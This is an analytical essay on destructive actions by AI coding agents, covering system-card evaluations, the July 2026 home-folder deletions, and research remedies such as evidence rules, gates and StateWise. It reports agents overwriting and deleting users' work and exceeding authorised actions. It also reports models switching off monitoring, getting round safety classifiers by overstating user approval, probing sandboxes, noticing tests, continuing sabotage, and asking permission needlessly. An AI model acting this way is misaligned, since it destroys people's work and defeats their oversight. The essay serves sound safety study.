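| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the original test but worse on the undo test, where it preserved the user's work in only 8 per cent of cases. Whatever it gained from training and instructions didn't carry over to this closely related task. In both tests the agent can erase the user's edits, but in the undo test the user has asked it to remove something, so it can't succeed by refusing to revert anything and has to work out which changes are its own.

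GPT-5.5 improved mostly at undoing its own changes. It undid them perfectly nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its rate of preserving the user's work rose by only four percentage points. As in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, undoing one change often erased another. GPT-5.5, the newest model at the time, still lost some of the user's work in 43 per cent of cases, although OpenAI chose difficult cases for the test.

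GPT-5.5 also made related mistakes in ordinary use, despite a good score on the original test. OpenAI took records of its own staff's coding sessions and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue them from the same point. GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did, and more often took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the extra misbehaviour was minor, but for a repair assistant, acting on a question means starting a repair when the user wanted a check.

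### Keeping the user's work and finishing the task

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the flagship Sol, the mid-sized Terra, and the small, fast Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a second score for the original test. This score counts an attempt as a success only if the model both preserved the user's data and completed the task correctly. The last two columns below follow from the first two by subtraction.

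| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished correctly | Harmless failure | Overwrote something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The combined score matters because an agent that refused every request would score 1.00 for avoidance but zero on the combined measure. GPT-5.5's 0.88 for avoidance is less impressive than it looks, since half of the attempts in which it preserved the user's data didn't produce a correct result.

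But the combined score counts a harmless failure and a destructive one as equally bad. GPT-5.5 and Sol tie at 0.44, but out of 100 tasks, Sol overwrites something in five more than GPT-5.5 does and fails harmlessly in five fewer. A programmer can retry an unfinished task but can't recover an afternoon's uncommitted work once it's overwritten. If overwriting a file is at all worse than failing harmlessly, GPT-5.5 did better in this test, even though OpenAI writes that Sol "matches" it.

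OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them so that the model could act more independently. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 still had those instructions when it scored 0.88 in this comparison. If it did, the newer model's training replaced most of the benefit of the instructions. If it didn't, the newer model is somewhat more likely to overwrite the user's work.

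For the same reason, scores are safe to compare only if they come from the same card and the instructions were the same. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in April and 0.88 in July because OpenAI reruns older models in their latest versions. The series from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.83 for Sol is therefore not a single trend.

Caution that OpenAI has trained into the model doesn't depend on instructions, which matters because a company that builds its own product on the model may write different ones or none. The scores don't measure this advantage of removing the cautious instructions.

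### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. Within a week, it had investigated a handful of reports from users whose files the model had unexpectedly deleted. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the explanation Thibault Sottiaux gave on OpenAI's behalf.

Sottiaux found that in most of these cases, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, which turned off the *sandbox* that normally confines the agent to one part of the system. The user also hadn't turned on automatic review, in which a second model examines risky commands and can block them. GPT-5.6 then tried to change a setting called HOME and ended up deleting the folder that HOME normally points to.

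The HOME variable holds the location of the user's personal folder, which on most computers contains nearly everything the user has made. Programs also use it to determine where to put their settings. An agent can avoid disturbing those settings by pointing HOME at a temporary folder before running a program, then deleting that folder afterwards.

This goes wrong if HOME doesn't have the value the agent expects. For example, an agent might change HOME for a single command. The next command uses the original value, so if it deletes the folder at HOME, it deletes the user's own home folder. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". It's easy to make because the deletion command is the same whichever folder HOME points to.

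The model did not print the value of HOME just before deleting, though this check takes a fraction of a second and changes nothing. Printing it would have put the real folder's name in the model's record and given the model a chance to stop.

OpenAI's training against overwriting probably couldn't have prevented this, because the model was trying to clean up a folder that it had apparently taken for its own. The training uses a simulated user to teach a model to leave other people's edits alone, which does little good when the model misidentifies whose files they are.

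### The warning in the system card

OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The company again had both models continue recorded coding sessions from its own staff, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A language model acting as a monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

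Sol received grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. The company suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was part of the cause. Instructions to keep going could make the problem worse. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long sessions, but stressed that the rates were low.

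An incident inside OpenAI shows how persistence can lead a model to delete the wrong data. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server). When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed their working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost.

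The missing names were a fault to diagnose. The user may have mistyped them, the machines may have been in another part of the system, or someone may have already deleted them. Sol could have safely searched elsewhere and then asked the user. A model that has learned to finish tasks despite obstacles can treat a missing name as another obstacle instead of as evidence that the instruction doesn't fit the situation.

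OpenAI published figures for these rates two months later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Across 54,218 recorded tasks, the monitor flagged Sol 73 times at grade 3 or higher, or about once every 740 tasks. That total includes deletions as well as other actions, such as switching off monitoring systems and uploading private data. Even this low rate produces many incidents in a widely used product, since a million tasks would lead to about 1,350 flags.

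These tasks came from OpenAI's staff, so the rate for other users could be higher or lower. And if few of OpenAI's engineers run Codex in a way that leads it to redirect HOME, simulating more of their tasks won't reveal that mistake.

### Sandboxes, reviewers and monitors

Codex already had the simplest protection against the HOME mistake, a sandbox that by default restricts changes to the folder the user is working in. A command to delete her whole home folder should therefore fail. This protection doesn't depend on predicting which mistake the model will make. But the sandbox can't protect the working folder itself, because the agent needs to change files there. The user's uncommitted edits are usually in that folder, and the training against overwriting is meant to protect them.

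Automatic review helps when a task requires access outside the sandbox. The reviewing model checks the command before it runs, and a command to delete everything at HOME should look suspicious even without any knowledge of the agent's plan. Users who chose full access without review had given up both the sandbox and the review.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also began to monitor all outside use in which the model operates tools. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning had given fairly good warning of destructive actions, because that model described planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI said this openness made destructive behaviour easier to detect and didn't necessarily mean there was more of it.

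Astra's reasoning contains less of this kind of evidence. OpenAI expects that actions alone would still reveal most highly destructive behaviour, which seems plausible for a command that deletes a folder. But unless the monitor can stop the command, it detects the deletion only after the files are gone, and they can't be recovered if there was no other copy.

### Asking the user first

OpenAI also gives its models a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval, and trains them to follow it. OpenAI sets some rules for high-risk actions, and developers can adjust others for their products. Because the policy is written text, OpenAI can change it as soon as a problem appears, without retraining the model.

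When tested on operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirmations for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for general confirmations, all close to GPT-5.5's scores. The tests have no separate score for deletion.

A model can also ask for permission too often. OpenAI has an environment that tests whether agents request permission when the task is clear and no policy requires it, and it treats such requests as a way of avoiding work. Users who get many needless requests will soon approve requests without reading them, which makes the necessary ones a weaker safeguard.

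Asking for confirmation would also have done little to prevent the HOME mistake if the question had been badly worded. Most people would say yes to "May I delete the temporary folder I created?" The question would have helped only if it had included the folder's actual location and perhaps the number of files in it, which the agent would have had to check before asking. Asking the user is therefore a poor substitute for a check the agent can make itself, although it works well for facts that only the user knows, such as whether she still needs the machine.

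### GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces

OpenAI tested the effect of the confirmation policy on Astra and the GPT-5.6 models in simulated office software, including email, project management and sales applications. To cause mistakes, it gave the tasks ambiguous instructions, resources with similar names and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes.

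| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Any unwanted outcome, without the policy | 19.7 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Any unwanted outcome, with the policy | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Without the policy, Astra took no destructive actions, while Sol took them 2.9 per cent of the time. With the policy, which users get by default, none of the four models took any. In this test, the older models did as well on destructive actions with the policy's written instructions as Astra did without them. The instructions were less effective against other mistakes. Even with them, Sol made unauthorised transactions 7.4 per cent of the time and Astra 4.3 per cent.

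Astra's result of zero doesn't prove that it never takes destructive actions. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks could have ended in one. If there were only 100, a model with a true rate close to Sol's could have completed them all without a destructive action.

The workplace results also lack the combined score that made the coding test informative. OpenAI reports how often the models caused an unwanted outcome but not how often they finished the work, so it is unclear whether Astra found the safe route each time or sometimes stopped early. In a description of Astra for businesses, OpenAI reports that it produced unintended outcomes 89 per cent less often than Sol in a computer-use test that included deleting data, but this figure doesn't show how often Astra finished the work either.

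When OpenAI repeated its simulation of staff coding sessions, Astra received 34 flags of grade 3 or higher, compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. The four examples OpenAI published for Astra all concern access and permissions, and none involves a deletion.

OpenAI cautions that Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded sessions in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. That makes awareness of the test a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out suspicions that Astra didn't write down.

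The monitor relies partly on the model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This matters less for deletions, which leave a command in the record, than for misbehaviour such as falsely claiming to have checked a result.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, along with a separate safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The September results are for the earlier model and may not apply to Astra. Behavior can worsen between releases. Sol, for example, was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to overwrite a user's work.

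### Avoiding an action and choosing an order

OpenAI trains its coding models to avoid destructive actions. The training rewards a model for leaving the user's edits in place, and later for removing only its own edits. The evaluations show that models have improved at this, though the changing instructions make it hard to know by how much. None of the evaluations measures whether a model takes diagnostic steps in a good order.

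Suppose a website stops responding because the server's disk is full. One agent reads the error log, which takes ten seconds, finds the cause and clears old temporary files. Another restarts the server, reinstalls the website's software, and reads the log only when neither has helped. Both leave the user's edits alone and get the site running, so both would receive full marks on OpenAI's combined measure. But the second agent restarted the server and reinstalled the software needlessly, and the restart erased the server's memory, which might have shown what had filled the disk.

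Training an agent to avoid destructive actions can also conflict with good troubleshooting. When a full disk takes a site down, someone has to delete files to fix it. An agent that has learned only to avoid deletion will leave the site down, while a good one will find out what the files are and then delete the ones nobody needs. An agent should run the delete command only after that check, and it can't learn this from a reward for avoiding the command.

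Developers could teach a coding agent to inspect files before deleting them by training it on pairs of tasks that look identical until it does. In one version, a folder called "old" contains only temporary data, and the agent should delete it. In the other, the folder contains the only copy of the user's notes, and the agent should keep it. If the two versions are equally common, an agent that always deletes the folder succeeds half the time, as does one that always keeps it. Only an agent that looks first can succeed every time, so ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to do so even if the score depended only on the final result.

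However, the mix of training tasks would have to be right. If only one folder in a hundred contained notes, an agent that never looked would succeed 99 per cent of the time, and a small penalty for slowness could make skipping the check the better policy. To prevent this, the developer could make notes more common in training than in real use, or penalize losing them far more heavily than leaving a task unfinished.

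## Evidence before irreversible steps: Anthropic's tests and two experiments

An agent can delete the folder or give up on the task without inspecting the folder first. Anthropic describes a test that penalises both in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited set of partners that April.

### Anthropic's test of destructive actions

The agent takes over partway through a task on a simulated production system, the kind that other people's work depends on. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. A destructive step would solve the problem, but nobody has authorised it.

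Suppose a nightly backup has stalled because another team's job has filled the disk. An agent that kills the job fails the test as "destructive", the label for disrupting other users or services. One that refuses immediately or stops at the first error message fails as "ineffective", because it hasn't ruled out a safe way to continue. To pass, the agent has to investigate and then do something prudent, such as writing the backup to a disk with free space.

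Anthropic counts destructive and ineffective runs separately, while OpenAI combines them in one score for its coding models. Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3 per cent of the time and was ineffective another 0.5 per cent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the card, gives total failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The last figure is the sum of Anthropic's two rates, so it overstates how often the model destroyed something. The older models' totals could also include many runs in which the model gave up without destroying anything.

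Another Claude model simulates the results of the agent's commands, so there is no real system to damage. The agent can sometimes tell that the results are simulated. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 per cent of transcripts, compared with roughly 1 per cent for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Inconsistencies in the simulated results prompted most of these remarks. A model that investigates thoroughly has more chances to notice a contradiction, so the test may be least reliable for the most careful models.

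Anthropic's system card doesn't identify the grader. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's evaluators are largely from the same family as the models they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection matters more for the "ineffective" label than for the "destructive" one. Most graders would agree that killing another team's job is destructive, but they could easily disagree about how much investigation is enough.

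For newer models, Anthropic's published summaries mostly describe the change in words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" from Opus 4.7. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goal. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model ignored explicit constraints less often than its predecessors. Neither the Opus 4.8 card nor the 5.1 card has a section on the destructive-action test, so neither adds a failure rate to the series.

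Anthropic reports that in a different test, which tempted Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September 2026) to leave its sandbox, the model tried to do so in 1.5 per cent of cases. Each time, it only read something outside the sandbox, stopped when it met a stronger barrier, and reported what it had done.

### Replaying a session up to the destructive act

Anthropic's second test uses recorded sessions in which its staff were working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a model deleted files, killed jobs or forced a Git operation without explicit permission. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive act and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each produce one next action. A language model then judged whether each action was destructive.

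Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6, whichever model had produced the original session. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports rates of 18 to 25 per cent for Mythos Preview and 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. A companion page, *Claude Code*, gives rates of about 15 and 40 per cent for sessions from Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the size of the gap depends heavily on which sessions the researchers replay.

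These rates are far higher than 0.3 per cent because the researchers picked moments at which a model had already gone wrong. If one session in 1,000 reached such a moment, and the model then acted destructively 20 per cent of the time, only one session in 5,000 would go wrong in this way. Even at these moments, both models avoided a destructive action more than half the time, so chance probably played a part in many of the original mistakes.

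Outside testers found a similar gap when they looked for sabotage of AI safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview never started any. When the testers gave it records that already contained small acts of sabotage, it continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases, and a later version did so in 7 per cent.

The replay test comes closer than most tests to measuring the order of steps because it examines the model's next action. But it examines only that one action, so an agent that lists a folder's contents passes even if it would have deleted them all a moment later. Running each replay for several more steps would show whether the agent checked before deleting and whether the result of the check affected what it did.

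Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for causes of destructive behaviour. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, amplifying internal patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Amplifying patterns associated with frustration, or with a cautious and analytical character, had the opposite effect. If a model's tendency to deliberate varies with its internal state, developers have good reason to enforce the check before an irreversible step from outside the model.

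### Undoing correct work after a false accusation

An agent that has done its checks and finished the job correctly can still destroy the result if somebody wrongly blames it for a later problem. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with 365 tasks in which the work was correct before the accusation. The project's files contained reasons for leaving the work alone, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were on systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

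In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error and asked the agent to sort it out. The certificate was working and had no replacement, so removing it would stop browsers from connecting to the site securely. Three models left it in place and asked the provider to investigate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the problem with removing it but removed it anyway.

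To measure the damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events after each run, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. The *over-correction rate* is the percentage of runs in which at least one of these events fails. When the models ran in Claude Code, the rate ranged from 12.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.66 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2 per cent.

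Stronger models often did the damage after finding the evidence against it. Opus 5 cited the evidence supporting the existing work before doing the damage in 11.52 per cent of its runs, more than half of those in which it did damage. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internals similarly indicated that the model represented its destructive actions as transgressive while it took them. A model can have the relevant fact and still fail to use it when choosing a step, as with the time-travel stories in Zhang's experiment.

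Having just built and tested the work didn't help agents either. They used evidence to resist the accusation about seven percentage points less often than when they had inherited the work with saved records, although the average damage was nearly the same. Even a recent check therefore offers limited protection unless something makes the agent return to it before deleting anything.

### An evidence rule and two gates

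Mao, Qian and colleagues tried three ways of doing that. The *evidence rule* is a written instruction. Before any rollback, deletion or reversal of verified work, the agent must present new evidence from the project's files that someone else could check. The agent keeps all its tools, so it can still disobey.

The *gate*, part of the software around the model, holds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time. A third version, the signal-triggered gate, switches on only when the recent conversation suggests that the agent has wrongly accepted blame or ignored evidence.

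The researchers tested these remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four different agent programs. The table combines the results. A false confession is a run in which the agent at least partly accepts the accusation. Average damage is the percentage of replayed events that fail, averaged over all runs.

| Remedy | Over-correction rate (per cent) | Average damage (per cent) | False confessions (per cent) |
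|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89 | 34.38 | 39.39 |
| Evidence rule | 13.15 | 11.38 | 17.26 |
| Gate | 11.91 | 9.56 | 23.11 |
| Signal-triggered gate | 10.82 | 8.88 | 18.53 |

A paragraph of instructions achieved most of what the gates did. But none of the remedies made the remaining accidents milder. When an agent did cause damage, between 80 and 87 per cent of the replayed events failed on average, with or without a remedy (the second column divided by the first).

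The rule's obvious weakness is that the model may not follow it. The gate doesn't depend on the model's obedience in the same way, but it has to detect destructive calls. A command that deletes a file is easy to detect, but an edit that redirects a delivery to the wrong folder is harder, which may explain some of the remaining damage.

The gate also leaves more false confessions. An agent that can't delete the certificate may still tell the manager that the certificate is at fault, and he may then delete it himself. The second confirmation is also weak because the person most likely to give it is the one who made the false accusation. An agent might also claim approval it doesn't have. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases of the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

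The biggest gap in the experiment is that every accusation is false, so an agent that refused every rollback would get a perfect score. Mao, Qian and colleagues leave true accusations to future work. The rule could do harm in those cases, because it accepts only evidence in the project's files, and the proof of a real fault may be on the provider's dashboard.

The rule prevents about 29 cases of damage per 100 false accusations. Suppose it also blocked 50 rollbacks per 100 true accusations, and that leaving a fault in place was as bad as breaking something that worked. By a rough calculation, the rule would then be worth having only if false accusations were at least 1.7 times as common as true ones. A blocked rollback is often less serious than this assumes, since the agent can roll back later once it has the evidence.

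The rule also treats all rollbacks alike, although many can be undone. The certificate's settings were probably recoverable from the project's history, and the main loss would have been the time the site spent offline. When a rollback takes a minute to reverse, trying it and watching the result can be a good check.

### StateWise: checking what the agent remembers

Sometimes the false claim comes from the agent's own notes. Coding agents often save facts for later tasks, such as where a project keeps its settings or whether a branch (a separate line of development) is protected against overwriting. If someone then protects the branch without updating the note, an agent that relies on the note may force its changes onto the branch and overwrite other people's work.

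Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, examined 100 recorded coding sessions and found 40 likely cases of an outdated fact leading to a failed task, an unsafe change or a correction by the user. Their system steps in when the agent proposes an action that would change something outside its own memory. It works as follows:

1. It removes or alters one stored fact at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the action depends on that fact.
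2. It checks whether each such fact is still true. If software can observe the answer, it runs a read-only check. If only the developer knows, it asks her a specific question.
3. It corrects any wrong fact in the agent's memory, and the agent plans again.
4. It compares the new action with the corrected facts, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If a fact remains unsettled or the action fails this comparison, the agent stops.

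In the branch example, StateWise finds that the plan to overwrite depends on the note, checks the branch's current protection and corrects the note. The agent then submits its changes for review instead.

The researchers tested this on 150 coding cases. The agent had to carry out an operation in 125 of them and stop safely in the other 25. With correct notes, an agent without StateWise handled 80.7 per cent of cases correctly. Corrupting a single note reduced this to 38.7 per cent and raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 42.7 per cent. With StateWise, the agent handled 93.3 per cent correctly despite the corrupted note and took no unsafe actions, though with only 150 cases the true rate of unsafe actions could still be up to about 2 per cent.

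Deleting the bad note worked poorly compared with correcting it. Unsafe actions fell to 9.3 per cent, but the agent handled only 45.3 per cent of cases correctly because it had lost information it needed. Telling the agent to inspect the current state didn't work well either. On a second set of 150 cases, an agent with this instruction made a fresh inspection in 105. It handled 42 per cent of the 150 correctly and acted unsafely in 15.3 per cent, while StateWise handled 88.7 per cent correctly.

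A written instruction was much less effective here than in the false-accusation experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and models, but their instructions also differed. The evidence rule names the actions that require evidence, while the instruction to inspect lets the agent decide when and what to inspect, and an agent that trusts its note sees no reason to do so.

Most of StateWise's benefit comes from finding and correcting the wrong fact rather than from its final gate. Removing the gate lowered performance by only 2.7 percentage points. Without the stage that checks whether facts are still true, the agent completed none of the tasks that required an operation.

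StateWise needs an engineer to specify in advance which facts each action may depend on and how to check them. This is a smaller version of the table of faults and tests that test sequencing requires. A similar check might have prevented the July 2026 deletions by OpenAI's model, but only if the engineer had thought to include the value of HOME. The experiments also covered only one wrong note at a time and used simulated answers from developers, while real developers may be wrong about their own projects.

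### Requiring a check without computing an order

The evidence rule, the gates and StateWise all require a check before a risky step, which test sequencing calls a precedence constraint. Nobody has to estimate how likely each fault is or how much the photographs are worth. Unlike strict ordering, the constraint lets the agent take a destructive step as soon as it has good enough evidence.

Rules this simple leave the rest of the order unspecified. An agent could run 20 useless checks before a useful one and still satisfy every rule. It could also cite evidence that is new and easy to check but doesn't distinguish between the possible causes. For a phone with a draining battery, a graph showing the drain is evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show that a factory reset would fix it. A better rule would require evidence that the proposed step addresses the cause, along with evidence that whatever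 it destroys is worthless or backed up.

The delay is usually small when the agent can do the check itself. Suppose a wrong deletion loses eight hours of work and a check takes ten seconds. If the check always catches the mistake, it saves time overall as long as more than one deletion in 2,880 would be wrong. Repeated checks take less time if the agent keeps the result. Peng and colleagues ran sequences of four tasks that started with a corrupted note. The agent with StateWise completed all three later tasks correctly in 90.6 per cent of the sequences, while none of the alternatives they tried on the corrupted notes did so in more than 3.1 per cent.

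Waiting for a person can take much longer. In Anthropic's production test, nobody is there to answer, so a gate that required a second confirmation would never open. During a real outage, the service might stay down until someone woke up. A gate that also accepts evidence avoids the wait, if the agent can get that evidence.

Even quick confirmations can take more time than they save. Suppose that one proposed deletion in 1,000 is wrong and that each confirmation request takes the user 30 seconds. If she catches half of the mistakes, each request saves her an average of 14 seconds, less than the time it takes. If she approves almost everything by habit and catches one mistake in ten, each request saves her about three seconds.

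Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were repeatedly asked for confirmation began to give it routinely, and poorly explained warnings were ignored. But neither they nor Mao, Qian and colleagues tested their systems with real users facing hundreds of requests. In the StateWise experiment, asking a simulated developer to approve each action prevented every unsafe action, a result that is probably optimistic. Rejecting a bad plan doesn't show the agent which of its facts is wrong, though, and it still handled only 36 per cent of cases correctly, including all 25 in which it should have stopped but only 29 of the 125 in which it had to act.

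StateWise uses the developer's attention more sparingly. It asks her only about things that software can't observe, such as her intentions, and each question names the fact in dispute. She would find it harder to answer "Do you still need the old branch?" out of habit than to click "Approve". Peng and colleagues define a measure of how often the system interrupts her, but they report results only for correctness and safety, so it isn't clear how many questions she would have to answer on a normal day.
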